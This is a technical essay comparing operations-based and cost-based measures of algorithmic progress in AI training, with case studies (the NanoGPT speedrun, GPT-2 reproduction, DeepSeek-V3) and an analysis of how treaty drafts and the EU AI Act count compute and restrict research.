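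At the operations-based rate of 1.68×, the expected saving would be only about 3.4 times, which would reverse the conclusion and make DeepSeek look well ahead. Amodei chose the right measure for his purpose, because he was comparing costs and, by his account, DeepSeek's innovations were mostly about engineering efficiency. Counting such gains for DeepSeek but leaving them out of the trend would have been unfair to the American companies.

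Byrnes doubts the 4× figure. He first read it as a claim about the whole period since 2018, which would require a total gain of at least 3,000-fold. He thinks better learning algorithms have contributed less than tenfold since the transformer and the correction of its training settings, and he suspects much of the remainder is double counting. In Amodei's defense, one reader pointed out that he had given a rate only for the present, and another had assumed that the multiplier included better data. Byrnes accepted the point about dates, though he would be surprised if progress were much faster now than in 2020, when there were presumably more easy gains to find.

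Multiplying Amodei's 4× by Epoch AI's growth in training operations double counts some gains. Amodei avoids this in his argument about DeepSeek, where he never multiplies the 4× by growth in compute. Suppose that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 1.3 in the 4×, and better use of the chips for 1.1. Algorithmic progress in the operations sense is then 2.8× a year. With operations growing 4.5× a year, effective compute grows 12.6× a year, but multiplying by the full 4× gives 18×. After five years, a forecast using 18× would be about six times too high.

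### Forecasts that start from dollars or chips

Economic models usually start from a budget, because they have to explain how much developers spend. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the economy, combines operations per dollar with algorithmic efficiency in a single measure of effective compute. If the figure for operations per dollar comes from data sheets, it leaves out changes in utilisation. Utilisation can't rise above 100%, so this omission arguably needs only a small, one-time correction over decades of exponential growth.

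We can check that defence on Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, because they give all their formulas. They ask whether small developers will fall ever further behind large ones. A small developer with a fixed budget of $1,000 gains 1.4× a year from cheaper hardware and 2.8× from better algorithms, a rate they take from the 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. Its effective compute therefore grows 3.92× a year. The largest developers also increase their spending by 3.57× a year, so their effective compute grows 14×. But the loss falls more and more slowly as compute increases, and the small developer's loss eventually starts to catch up. The gap is widest after

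T = ln[ln(14) ÷ ln(3.92)] ÷ (α × ln(3.57))

years, where α = 0.155 is the exponent of the scaling curve. This gives about 3.3 years.

The calculation leaves out utilisation, but this hardly matters. If utilisation rose 10% a year for everyone, the small developer's effective compute would grow 4.31× a year, part of the large developers' growth in operations would come from utilisation instead of spending, and the gap would be widest after 3.2 years. Other inputs matter much more. With an efficiency gain of 1.1× a year, the lowest published estimate, the gap would peak after about 7 years, and with Ho's 10× it would peak after 2. By their own account, the peak comes after about 10 years with an older value of α. They say that their conclusions do not depend much on such choices, which is true of whether the gap eventually narrows but not of when.

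They also model a user who has a fixed budget for running a model, and switch to prices to do so. They take the slowest decline in Epoch AI's token price data, 9× a year, and conclude that the size of model the user can run grows 9× a year. That decline already includes the effect of cheaper hardware, but their formula multiplies the inference gain by a separate hardware term of 1.4. Entering 9 as the inference gain therefore gives 12.6× and counts the hardware improvement twice.

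The conclusion holds here too. In their model, the effective compute of the model the user can run grows with the square of its size, times the 2.8× from better training. The user catches up with the largest developers if that product exceeds 14, so the affordable size must grow by more than about 2.2× a year. Both 9× and 12.6× are well above this, as is the 4.6× a year that *The Price of Progress* found for open-weight models on GPQA Diamond. A price-based rate is also appropriate here, since the user benefits as much from a better kernel as from a better design.

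The same kind of switch occurs with chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes the operations a dollar buys from the performance each operation yields. It then uses the operations-based rate of 3× a year to conclude that a model which needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. Two years at 3× would reduce the number to about 1,100 if utilisation and number format stayed the same. If developers also moved from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic and got the full doubling in speed, they would need only about 560. The paper concludes that anyone monitoring AI training has to watch more and more compute to catch a run of a given capability. Including gains from kernels and formats would strengthen that argument, because the run would need even fewer chips.

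### Where the mixture changes the answer

Mixing the two measures does more damage when a forecast compares a growth rate with a nearby threshold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI research could accelerate on its own with a fixed stock of chips and human researchers. In his model this requires AI to take over research tasks fast enough, and it also requires AI to become cheap to run fast enough. His baseline meets the first condition comfortably. For the second, efficiency has to grow faster than the input of research labour:

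efficiency returns = growth in efficiency ÷ growth in research labour > 1

Tadepalli estimates that research labour grows by 0.86 a year in natural logarithms, or about 2.4×. For efficiency, he averages four estimates, one based on prices and three on operation counts.

| Estimate | Basis | Yearly growth (log) | Weight | Efficiency returns on this estimate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress*, GPQA Diamond | prices, adjusted for hardware | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
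| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, language models | operations | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, image classifiers | operations | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, gains that do not depend on scale | operations | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |
| Weighted average | mixed | 0.92 | | 1.07 |

The average of 1.07 is just above the threshold, but that result depends on how the two kinds of estimate are combined. The price-based estimate alone is 1.36, clearly above the threshold, while the three operations-based estimates average 0.78, below it.

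But the difference between the two senses explains only part of this. Without the estimate of 0.09, the operations-based average is 1.11. Unlike the others, that estimate leaves out scale-dependent gains. One argument for including it is that the model holds compute fixed, and scale-dependent gains come from increasing compute. Whether to include the estimate matters more than whether to measure in operations or prices.

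Tadepalli gives reasons for combining the sources. His model needs the efficiency of running AI systems. The price data measure this, but they cover few models, two benchmarks and a short period. The three other estimates concern training, but they span about a decade and measure compute directly in operations. He also notes that the price-based rate is close to the pretraining rate, though that may be a coincidence.

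Either sense is defensible for his question. A better kernel lets a fixed stock of chips run more automated researchers, which favours the cost sense. But his condition is about growth that feeds on itself indefinitely, and any part of the 1.17 that came from better kernels would eventually run out, which is a reason to count operations instead.

His most quoted number, an explosion in 49% of simulations, therefore deserves little weight, and he says it isn't a probability. The share is 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. His finding that the rate of efficiency growth is the largest source of uncertainty is much more reliable. Knowing that rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. According to Tadepalli, earlier modellers, including the forecasting group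 AI Futures Project, used a simpler growth model with a single stock of research efficiency. Such a model cannot separate gains that will run out from gains that can continue.

In one case, confusing dollars with operations reverses a published result. In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, Hao and Merrill (2026) calculate how fast a profit-maximising company would increase its training spending. In the version they consider a reasonable default, spending can grow by at most 4.11× a year, the product of 3× for algorithmic efficiency and 1.37× for operations per dollar. They compare this limit on dollars spent with the actual growth in training operations, 5× a year, and conclude that companies are increasing training too fast to maximise profit.

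But the limit applies to growth in dollars spent, while the 5× is growth in operations. Each year a dollar buys 1.37 times as many operations as the year before, so spending has grown by only 5 ÷ 1.37, or about 3.65× a year. That is below the limit, so in the default version the data do not show that companies are overspending. Their broader conclusion still holds, because they also found that the most permissive version of the model allows the present growth.

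The slip also affects their claim about a future in which hardware stops improving. The limits then fall to 3× a year in the default version and 4.66× in the most permissive one, and they report that current spending growth exceeds both. That would be true if developers kept increasing operations by 5× a year, because without cheaper hardware their spending would also have to grow 5×. If spending kept growing at 3.65×, it would exceed only the default limit.

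## How large the difference between the two measures has been

On the same chips at the same rental price, the cost gain equals the operations gain multiplied by the change in how many operations a chip delivers per hour. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, an online essay, includes much the same quantity in a "hardware efficiency factor", which covers chips that idle while waiting for memory and number formats that use fewer bits. If this factor has stayed close to 1, the two measures give nearly the same historical gains. Measuring it requires an operation count and a running time for the same work, and developers seldom publish both.

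### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best-documented case is the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contestants use eight H100s to train a model with at most about 124 million active parameters as fast as possible to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text. The first time to beat, in May 2024, was the 45 minutes taken by Karpathy's llm.c, a reimplementation of GPT-2. METR (2026) counts 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, when the time stood at 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. Because the chips, data and target stay the same, training time measures progress in the fixed-hardware version of the cost sense.

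Gundlach used two AI tools, Claude and Codex, to estimate the training tokens and operations used for each record. Operations fell almost as fast as training time. Over the whole contest, the reduction in operations accounts for a speed-up of roughly 28×, and everything else, including better kernels, higher utilisation and shorter number formats, accounts for about 1.1×.

Gundlach puts the gain in operations at about 1.6× a year. This averages the 28× gain over the seven years from GPT-2's release in 2019 to 2026, because the contest started from a 2019 design. Over the contest's 22 months the rate was closer to 6× a year, but contestants spent much of that time catching up with published research. By METR's classification, ideas imported from papers and libraries account for 6.7× of the speed-up, adapted ideas for 3.0× and new inventions for 1.6×.

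The 28× and the 1.1× have different starting points. The model in llm.c dated from 2019, but its software dated from 2024 and already had FlashAttention, fused kernels and a modern compiler. According to the documentation of nanoGPT, an older training program of Karpathy's, switching on PyTorch's compiler cut a training step from about 250 to 135 milliseconds, a factor of 1.85. The speedrun's baseline already included gains like this one. The 28× therefore covers seven years of changes in model design and the 1.1× covers two years of changes in software, so comparing them makes the software look less important than it was.

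The 1.1× is also a net figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that a newer version of PyTorch made the record run 9% faster on its own. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) describes a custom 8-bit output layer that was also in the record program by July 2025. Two such changes would account for most of the 1.1×, so other changes probably lowered the delivered rate. Overhead may be one cause, because the official time includes loading data and warming up the kernels, which take a larger share of an 86-second run than of a 45-minute one.

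Three of the four records that METR credits partly to AI agents came at least partly from faster execution. One agent improved distributed training, one fused a kernel, and one changed how a kernel reads memory. METR rated none of the four ideas as deep. In a later analysis, METR reported that there were 82 records by April 2026 and that the speed-up had reached 33×.

The 1.1× figure is uncertain because the operation counts are AI-made estimates, and a 20% error in the total would change it to 0.9 or 1.3. Gundlach found a larger gap between time and operations in the contest's medium track, which started from a model of 350 million parameters. The first record there lacked the data for an operation count, so he started from a later one. The 28× figure is uncertain too. His team's earlier experiments predict a 2.85-fold gain for 2019 to 2023, while the speedrun's yearly rate implies a 6.8-fold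 gain. He suspects that some of the tricks work only on small models or only on this benchmark.

A more basic limit is that the contest runs on one server, whose eight chips exchange data quickly. Large runs lose much of their speed to communication between servers, and the contest can't measure the work that goes into preventing that loss.

### Retraining GPT-2

For the years before 2024, the evidence comes from the falling cost of reproducing GPT-2. OpenAI's largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, cost roughly $43,000 to $50,000 to train in 2019. Karpathy reproduced it in 2024 for $672. Gundlach starts from the higher figure, which gives a 74-fold saving, and divides out two factors. Karpathy needed about a third as many operations because he used better text and repeated it fewer times, and Gundlach estimates in his appendix that hardware improved by 11×. Gundlach attributes the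 remaining factor of about 2.25× to software and utilisation.

The hardware figure is too high. The appendix compares Google's TPU v3, at 420 trillion operations per second for $8 an hour, with an H100 at 1,979 trillion for $3.44. The 1,979 applies to 8-bit numbers or to sparse matrices, but Karpathy's run used 16-bit numbers and dense matrices, for which the peak is 989. The correction halves the hardware gain and doubles the remainder:

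| | H100 at 1,979 trillion | H100 at 989 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in peak operations per dollar | 11 | 5.5 |
| Remainder if GPT-2 cost $50,000 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Remainder if GPT-2 cost $43,000 | 1.9 | 3.9 |

If we have accounted correctly for hardware and operations, the remainder should equal the rise in utilisation, which we can estimate separately. For the 100 billion tokens that Gundlach assumes for GPT-2, the formula gives 6 × 1.5 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹ = 9 × 10²⁰ operations. Over 5,376 TPU-hours, this is 47 trillion operations per second, or 11% of the TPU's peak. Karpathy's $672 bought about 195 H100-hours, and his 30 billion tokens took 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations, or 39% of the dense 16-bit peak over that time. Utilisation therefore rose about 3.5-fold. This agrees with the 3.9 in the table, which assumes a 3-fold saving in operations, whereas these token counts give 3.3.

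The least certain number here is GPT-2's token count, because OpenAI did not publish how many passes the model made through its training text. Gundlach assumes ten. Epoch AI's database lists 12 as the most credible value and about 20 as the average of the estimates. Gundlach avoided 20 because it pushed his remainder below 1, implying that software had become worse. With the corrected hardware figure, 20 passes give a remainder of about 2, so that reason for rejecting it no longer applies.

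GPT-2 may also have taken more operations than ten passes imply. A reader of Steven Byrnes's essay estimated that the TPU reaches about 95% of its peak on pure matrix multiplication, and a GPU about 60%. A whole training run never gets close to that, but 11% of peak would be low for such a chip. The remainder therefore seems likely to be closer to 2 than to 4.5, though Gundlach allows for a threefold error in either direction, which would put the 4.5 anywhere from 1.5 to 14.

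Multiplying the remainder by the speedrun's 1.1× gives between 2.5× and 5× for the seven years from 2019 to 2026, or 1.14× to 1.26× a year from running the same arithmetic faster. The operations gain over the same period is 1.6× a year on the speedrun alone, and about 2.2× when Gundlach includes better data and better use of it. The 2.5× to 5× estimate combines a large model before 2024 with a small one afterwards, so it is only a rough guide.

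Karpathy's newer program, nanochat, allows a second check. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Karpathy says it trained in 3.04 hours on eight H100s, for about $73. Byrnes guessed that the 600-fold saving over GPT-2 was the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 40 from fewer operations and 2.5 from optimisations. His factor of 6 assumes that operations per dollar improved by 30% a year for seven years. This matches the hardware's peak speeds in dense 16-bit arithmetic, since an H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second for $3 an hour, or 6.3 times as many operations per dollar as the TPU.

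Nanochat's 24.3 H100-hours could deliver at most 8.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, about a tenth of the 9 × 10²⁰ estimated for GPT-2, so the number of operations fell at least 10-fold. If nanochat ran at 40% of peak speed, operations fell 26-fold and utilisation rose 3.6-fold. Byrnes's split, a 40-fold operations gain and a 2.5-fold software gain, would put nanochat at about 28% of peak. That is possible, but a somewhat smaller operations gain and a larger software gain fit the usual range of utilisation better. If GPT-2 took 20 passes, a 2.5-fold software gain would imply 55% utilisation, and the estimates of both gains would change too.

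Moving to 8-bit arithmetic doubles the peak rate of operations but has sped up training by much less. Blockchain News' *FP8 Training Reduces GPT-2 Training Time to 2.91 Hours with H100 GPUs* relays Karpathy's report that it shortened the nanochat run by 4.3%. In a larger test by PyTorch's developers, 2,500 training steps took 24 hours with 8-bit numbers and 31 hours 19 minutes with 16-bit ones, making the 8-bit run about 1.3 times as fast. Lockwood's *Low precision training* attributes the wide variation in results to the H100's lack of circuits for scaling factors on small blocks of numbers.

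Parker Whitfill estimated a 707-fold speed-up on fixed hardware since the original GPT-2, according to METR, which lists this alongside about 75× for Gundlach. The two numbers measure different things, because the 75 appears to be $50,000 ÷ $672, which includes the effect of cheaper chips and stops in 2024. METR puts the gain from using fewer operations at about 1.6× to 1.7× a year for both Whitfill and Gundlach, which comes to between 27× and 41× over seven years. To reach Whitfill's 707×, faster execution would then have to supply a further factor of 17 to 26.

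That is several times the remainder from the GPT-2 costs, and the choice of chip could explain it. If the 2019 program ran on an H100 in 32-bit arithmetic, the peak would be 67 trillion operations per second, against 989 trillion in 16-bit. Switching to 16-bit could then make the program almost 15× faster with no change in the operation count, and METR lists that switch among the gains in the 707. OpenAI saved no money this way, because the TPUs of 2019 already multiplied matrices in a 16-bit format. The two measures differ by around 20× when the baseline is old software running on the same new chip, and by perhaps 2× to 5× when each year's programs run on that year's chips.

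### Utilisation in large runs

GPT-2 and the speedrun are tiny by present standards. For large runs, the most convenient list is in a reader's comment on Byrnes's essay, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*. Its writer disclosed that Claude 4.6 had written most of it, with many corrections. The list covers six years:

| Run | Year | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
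| Megatron-LM | 2019 | one V100 | 30% |
| PaLM | 2022 | 6,000 TPU v4s | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 16,000 H100s | 38–43% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | 32,000 H100s | 39% |

The highest figure is 1.8 times the lowest, and the commenter concluded that software for running the arithmetic had contributed about 2×, not the 20× that an earlier version of the essay allowed. The Llama 3.1 figure agrees with the one that Wani and colleagues cite. The Megatron-LM figure isn't really comparable with the others because it is for a single chip, which doesn't have to wait for other chips. Without it, the highest figure is only 1.45 times the lowest, and the series doesn't rise. The Llama 4 figure is 39% of the 16-bit peak, which would be about 20% of the 8-bit peak.

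Other technical reports widen the range, from 18% for the Beam model to 56% for *Deep Ignorance*, but show no trend. The commenter's "less than 2×" therefore describes well-tuned runs that their developers chose to publish, and is too narrow for runs in general. Even if utilisation had risen from 30% to 55% between 2019 and 2024, it would have added only about 13% a year to the cost gain, compared with the 2.8× a year that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate for operations.

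### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on H800 chips and Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on H100s, and these two large models can be compared directly on both operations and chip time. Josephson attributes DeepSeek's efficiency to a new form of attention, the mixture-of-experts design and mixed-precision training. Mixed precision saves chip time but not operations, so if it mattered much, DeepSeek should have saved a larger share of chip hours than of operations.

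Both developers published their token counts. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion and trained on about 15.6 trillion. The standard formula gives:

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 3.79 × 10²⁵ | 3.29 × 10²⁴ | 11.5 |
| Chip-hours | 30.84 million | 2.788 million | 11.1 |
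| Operations per chip-hour | 1.23 × 10¹⁸ | 1.18 × 10¹⁸ | 1.04 |
| Share of the dense 16-bit peak | 35% | 33% | 1.04 |

In this case, the saving in operations and the saving in chip time agree to within 4%, although Sanderson and colleagues were right to worry that the ratio of chip-hours might be a poor substitute for the ratio of operations.

The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the formula omits attention, which makes up a larger share of the work in a model with as few active parameters as DeepSeek's. A fuller count would probably put DeepSeek's delivered rate about a tenth above Meta's. The hours also cover different work, since DeepSeek's total includes about 0.12 million hours of later training on longer passages and on following instructions. Without those hours, the two delivered rates agree to within 1%.

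DeepSeek did 8-bit arithmetic for much of the run, and its engineers wrote custom low-level code for communication between chips, but it only matched the rate that Meta reached with 16-bit numbers. If the 8-bit format had doubled that rate, the run would have taken about 1.3 million chip-hours. It took twice that, probably because DeepSeek's other choices slowed the chips down. Mixture-of-experts models spend a lot of time sending tokens between chips, and the H800, which NVIDIA made to comply with American export rules, has the H100's peak rate for this arithmetic but slower links to other chips. The low-level work therefore probably helped DeepSeek a good deal, but the comparison with Llama doesn't show the gain because these slowdowns offset it.

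Developers of the largest commercial models seldom publish the numbers needed for this calculation, but it can be done for smaller runs on the same generation of chip. The reported totals give 1.59 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip-hour for the five models in *Neurograf v1*, 2.0 × 10¹⁸ for *Deep Ignorance* and about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ for Karpathy's GPT-2. The total number of operations grows by a factor of about 140,000 between the GPT-2 run and Llama 3.1, while operations per chip-hour stay within a factor of 1.7 across all five cases. Converting H100-hours into operations at a flat 1.4 × 10¹⁸ per hour would therefore give an error of no more than about 30% in any of them.

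### Gains that keep larger runs possible

Developers invest heavily in kernels, compilers and communication software even though the delivered rate has changed so little. Gundlach's explanation is that most of this work makes larger runs possible, because data movement limits how large a model can be. Without work on memory and parallel training, many of today's models would be impractical to train.

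Byrnes makes a related argument, citing the Red Queen's line from Lewis Carroll about running to stay in the same place. Faster chips and larger clusters push utilisation down, and engineers push it back up. A V100 could do 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second and read about 450 billion 16-bit numbers per second from its main memory, so a program had to perform about 280 operations per number to keep the chip busy. On an H100 the figure is about 590. Software that was just good enough to keep a V100 busy would leave an H100 idle for much of the time, even before the work is spread across thousands of chips.

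This argument depends on what the new cluster would have delivered with the old software, which nobody observes. Byrnes guesses that the gap could be 20× against a first, careless implementation and 3× against one that engineers have improved for some months. The commenter's figures on utilisation don't refute this, because they measure each year's hardware running that year's software. Byrnes accepted them and rewrote his essay to keep the two comparisons apart. Pangu Ultra MoE is a rare published before-and-after case on one kind of chip. Its 1.6-fold gain in utilisation, on a cluster that grew by half over the same period, is closer to Byrnes's lower figure.

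These improvements also sped up work on models that anyone could already train. FlashAttention shortened training even for Sanderson and colleagues' small models, and PyTorch's compiler nearly doubled the speed of a program that already worked. But developers get each of these savings only once, whereas the number of operations needed to reach a given loss has kept falling.

When kernel work does allow a larger run, its effect appears as growth in training compute, because the additional chips perform operations they would otherwise have lost to waiting. Comparing successive large runs therefore captures almost none of the effect as algorithmic progress in either sense. Changing only the software on a fixed set of chips would capture all of it, but developers have little reason to pay to run a large model on expensive hardware with outdated software.

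## What treaty drafts and laws mean by algorithmic progress

Drafters of AI treaties and laws refer to better algorithms either to restrict the research that produces them or to explain why a limit on training compute will go out of date. They seldom state which meaning of algorithmic progress they intend, and the research clauses discussed below never mention kernels or compilers. The definitions and the rules for counting operations usually show what a clause would cover.

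*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) has the broadest definition. Article I defines "algorithmic improvement" as an advance in AI "algorithms, methodologies, architectures, or techniques" that either improves capabilities or reduces the "computational resources, data, time, or cost" of developing advanced systems. This is the cost sense, because the definition includes time and cost. A method that makes 8-bit training work qualifies, and so does a kernel that shortens training if it counts as a technique, which is a natural reading. A fall in hardware rental prices does not qualify, because it isn't an advance in AI techniques, so the definition comes close to the fixed-hardware version of the cost sense.

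Nothing in the treaty depends on this definition, though, because Articles II to XII never use the term. They ban AI systems above a cap of 10²⁴ operations but do not restrict research on algorithms. Article III provides for a yearly review of the cap. The stated reason for the review is that "algorithmic progress" and other improvements, such as new prompting techniques, will let developers build dangerous systems with fewer computing resources. The treaty does not define "algorithmic progress".

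A review of this kind should use the loss-per-operation meaning. If better kernels raise utilisation from 40% to 60%, a run at the cap costs a third less, so more developers can afford one, but the model it produces is no more capable. Delegates who applied the Article I definition might lower the cap to 6.7 × 10²³ operations to offset the saving, and so forbid models that were acceptable a year earlier.

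### How the texts count an operation

Miotti's treaty defines a FLOP as a single-precision (32-bit) operation. Developers now do most training arithmetic with 16 or 8 bits, and the treaty has no rule for converting these operations into 32-bit ones. At least three readings are possible:

| Reading of the 10²⁴ cap | 16-bit operations allowed | 8-bit operations allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Only 32-bit operations count | no limit | no limit |
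| Every operation counts as one | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| Operations count in proportion to their bits | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁴ |

The first reading would leave most current training unregulated. Under the last reading, a developer who moved from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic without losing accuracy could do twice as many operations under the same cap and train a more capable model.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the best-developed draft, closes this gap. The draft, from MIRI's technical governance team, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Article II counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the total operations in the format used, "whichever is higher".

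The draft doesn't define "equivalent", but presumably an 8-bit operation equals half a 16-bit one and a 32-bit operation equals two. A run of 10²⁴ 8-bit operations is then equivalent to 5 × 10²³ 16-bit operations, and the rule uses the higher figure, 10²⁴. A run of 6 × 10²³ 32-bit operations is equivalent to 1.2 × 10²⁴ and exceeds the cap. A developer who switches from 16 bits to 8 saves time and money but can't run more operations under the cap, which is what the operations sense of algorithmic progress implies.

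The same rule appears in the *Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In both texts, Article II counts the operations "done", which suggests the executed count rather than the formula count. If so, recomputing the whole forward pass to save memory increases the operations counted against the allowance by a third for the same model, while fast matrix multiplication reduces them. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges unresolved ambiguities in how to count operations.

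Article 51 of the EU AI Act also sets a threshold in operations. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Article 3(67) defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers. The definition doesn't specify a number of bits, so an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 32-bit one.

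In programming, "assignment" means storing a value, so a literal reader could count every copy of a number to memory as an operation. On that reading, FlashAttention's ninefold cut in memory traffic would reduce the number of operations. None of the estimates of training compute described earlier counts copies as operations.

An annex to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models gives two approaches to estimating training compute, one based on hardware and the other on architecture. The choice matters when new kernels raise chip utilisation. If a developer starts from chip time and assumes 40% utilisation when the actual figure has risen to 60%, it would estimate a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations at 8 × 10²⁴, below the threshold. Developers can avoid this error more easily than outside analysts because they can measure their own utilisation.

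### Which research the drafts restrict

Both the book treaty and MIRI's draft restrict research in their Article VIII, but the wording differs:

| | Book treaty | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Methods covered | "methods used to create frontier models" | methods for training general-purpose AI systems |
| Gain that brings research under the clause | better capabilities, or better "efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use" | significantly better capabilities, or a dramatic cut in "computational resources" |
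| Training outside large data centres | distributed methods, and methods optimised for widely available or consumer hardware | distributed methods that would enable superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and methods optimised to evade the compute thresholds |
| Chips | fabrication, and design of faster or more efficient chips | the same |

Article VIII of the book treaty gives no unit for "efficiency", and in ordinary usage a kernel that shortens training makes development more efficient. The definition of "methods used to create frontier models" also supports the cost sense. It lists "parallelism strategies", which are ways of dividing a training run among many chips. A better strategy keeps the chips busier or makes a larger run possible, but the model still needs the same operations. The list therefore includes at least one type of improvement that counts only in the cost sense.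 It doesn't mention kernels, but it is open-ended and ends with "other training methods".

Two clauses of the treaty each cover part of the work on number formats. Designing circuits for a new 8-bit format is chip design, while working out how to train in that format without losing accuracy, as Mishra and colleagues did before their chips had the circuits, improves a training method. The treaty restricts both, so it matters little here whether the work counts as hardware or software.

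The boundary between training a model and running it is less clear. The article covers efficiency in "deployment, or use", but its definition of covered methods excludes any that do not change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting. A kernel that runs a finished model faster does not change its parameters, so the definition seems to exclude it. Converting the parameters to 4-bit numbers does change them, so the definition would cover that, although both methods make the model more efficient to run. The drafters probably meant to exclude prompting and did not consider kernels.

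The book treaty's clause on consumer hardware could also cover a kernel that makes training fast on gaming cards. MIRI's draft has no such clause, but its commentary suggests the coalition's technical body might later need to restrict research into consumer hardware that can train AI efficiently.

Clause (a) of MIRI's article is narrower than the book's and harder to classify. "Computational resources" can mean operations or chips, and the commentary supports both readings. Scher and colleagues write that the agreement must stop capabilities from improving "even when holding the amount of training FLOP constant", which is the operations sense. They then say that the ban would need to cover all research that might make AIs more efficient to train, which they equate with "algorithmic progress". They also worry that someone could train dangerous AIs with only a few chips, and a faster kernel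 reduces the number of chips needed. The article doesn't use the term defined in Article II, so the mention of "parallelism strategies" there doesn't help interpret clause (a).

The interpretation of "dramatically" may affect more cases than which meaning of algorithmic progress is used. Raising utilisation from 40% to 60% saves a third of the chip time, and PyTorch's developers got about a 1.3-fold speed-up from 8-bit numbers. Few people would call either gain dramatic. But the same test would also leave most changes to model design unrestricted, since Gundlach and colleagues found that most modern transformer components reduced operations by less than a factor of 2. An official who judged each innovation separately would allow nearly all of them, which conflicts with the commentary's phrase "all research". The agreement leaves the interpretation to a Research Controls division, which can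 also change the boundaries of restricted research.

The agreement could still cover kernels in other ways. Article VIII also restricts research that would undermine verification, and a large enough speed-up might do that by letting a small unmonitored cluster finish a prohibited run sooner. Training runs above 10²² operations may use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors read the training code before the run starts and, according to MIRI's post on the thresholds, would flag any algorithm developed after the agreement. They would therefore have to decide whether a new kernel for an old matrix multiplication is a new technique. Article VII also allows the technical body to limit the precision, speed or memory bandwidth at which monitored chips operate. The stated purpose of the precision limits is to distinguish AI work from other computing, but they could remove the benefit of 8-bit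 training without restricting any research.

### From fewer operations to fewer chips

Scher and colleagues justify the research restrictions by citing an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls 3× a year. They infer that the size of the chip clusters governments must monitor also falls 3× a year. If that continued, they argue, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough to train a dangerous AI.

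The second step needs an extra assumption. In the symbols of the cost identity, with T for the time the developer is willing to wait, the number of chips N required for a run is

N = F ÷ (P × u × T)

With T fixed, a threefold fall in the operations F cuts N threefold only if P × u, the rate at which each chip delivers operations, stays constant. The draft measures clusters in H100-equivalents, which corrects for most of the effect of faster chips but not for better software:

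| Change over a year, besides 3× fewer operations | Operations delivered per chip | Fall in the cluster needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | same | 3× |
| Utilisation rises from 40% to 50% | 1.25× | 3.75× |
| 8-bit replaces 16-bit, with the full doubling in speed | 2× | 6× |
| Both | 2.5× | 7.5× |
| Utilisation falls from 40% to 30% | 0.75× | 2.25× |

The evidence in the previous section suggests that the assumption was roughly true of large runs, because operations per H100-hour differed by no more than a factor of 1.7 among the five cases. It is less safe for the clusters an inspector would look for. Developers of the largest models lose much of the gain from better software to slow communication within ever bigger clusters, while someone training on fewer chips each year keeps more of it. If software gains were 1.14× to 1.26× a year, the range estimated from the GPT-2 comparisons and the speedrun,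 the necessary cluster would shrink 3.4× to 3.8× a year. After five years it would be 470 to 770 times smaller, rather than 240 times smaller.

The limit on unmonitored clusters includes some allowance for this. Scher and colleagues set it at 16 H100-equivalents. They calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, which they call "realistic but optimistic". That is about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip-hour, roughly two to three times the rate in the large runs examined earlier. With 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, reaching 10²⁴ would take five years. Even if better kernels raised utilisation to 100% with 8-bit arithmetic, it would still take one year.

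Shorter number formats could reduce the time needed further, because of how the draft defines an H100-equivalent. The definition is 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second or a "Total Processing Performance" of 15,840, which is the peak rate multiplied by the number of bits. An H100 scores 15,840 in both 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, since halving the bits doubles the rate. A chip that matched it in those formats and did 4-bit operations at twice its 8-bit rate would still count as one H100-equivalent. Sixteen such chips, running at 50% utilisation, would reach 10²⁴ operations in one year. This assumes that 4-bit training works well enough, which is what a researcher on number formats would be trying to achieve.

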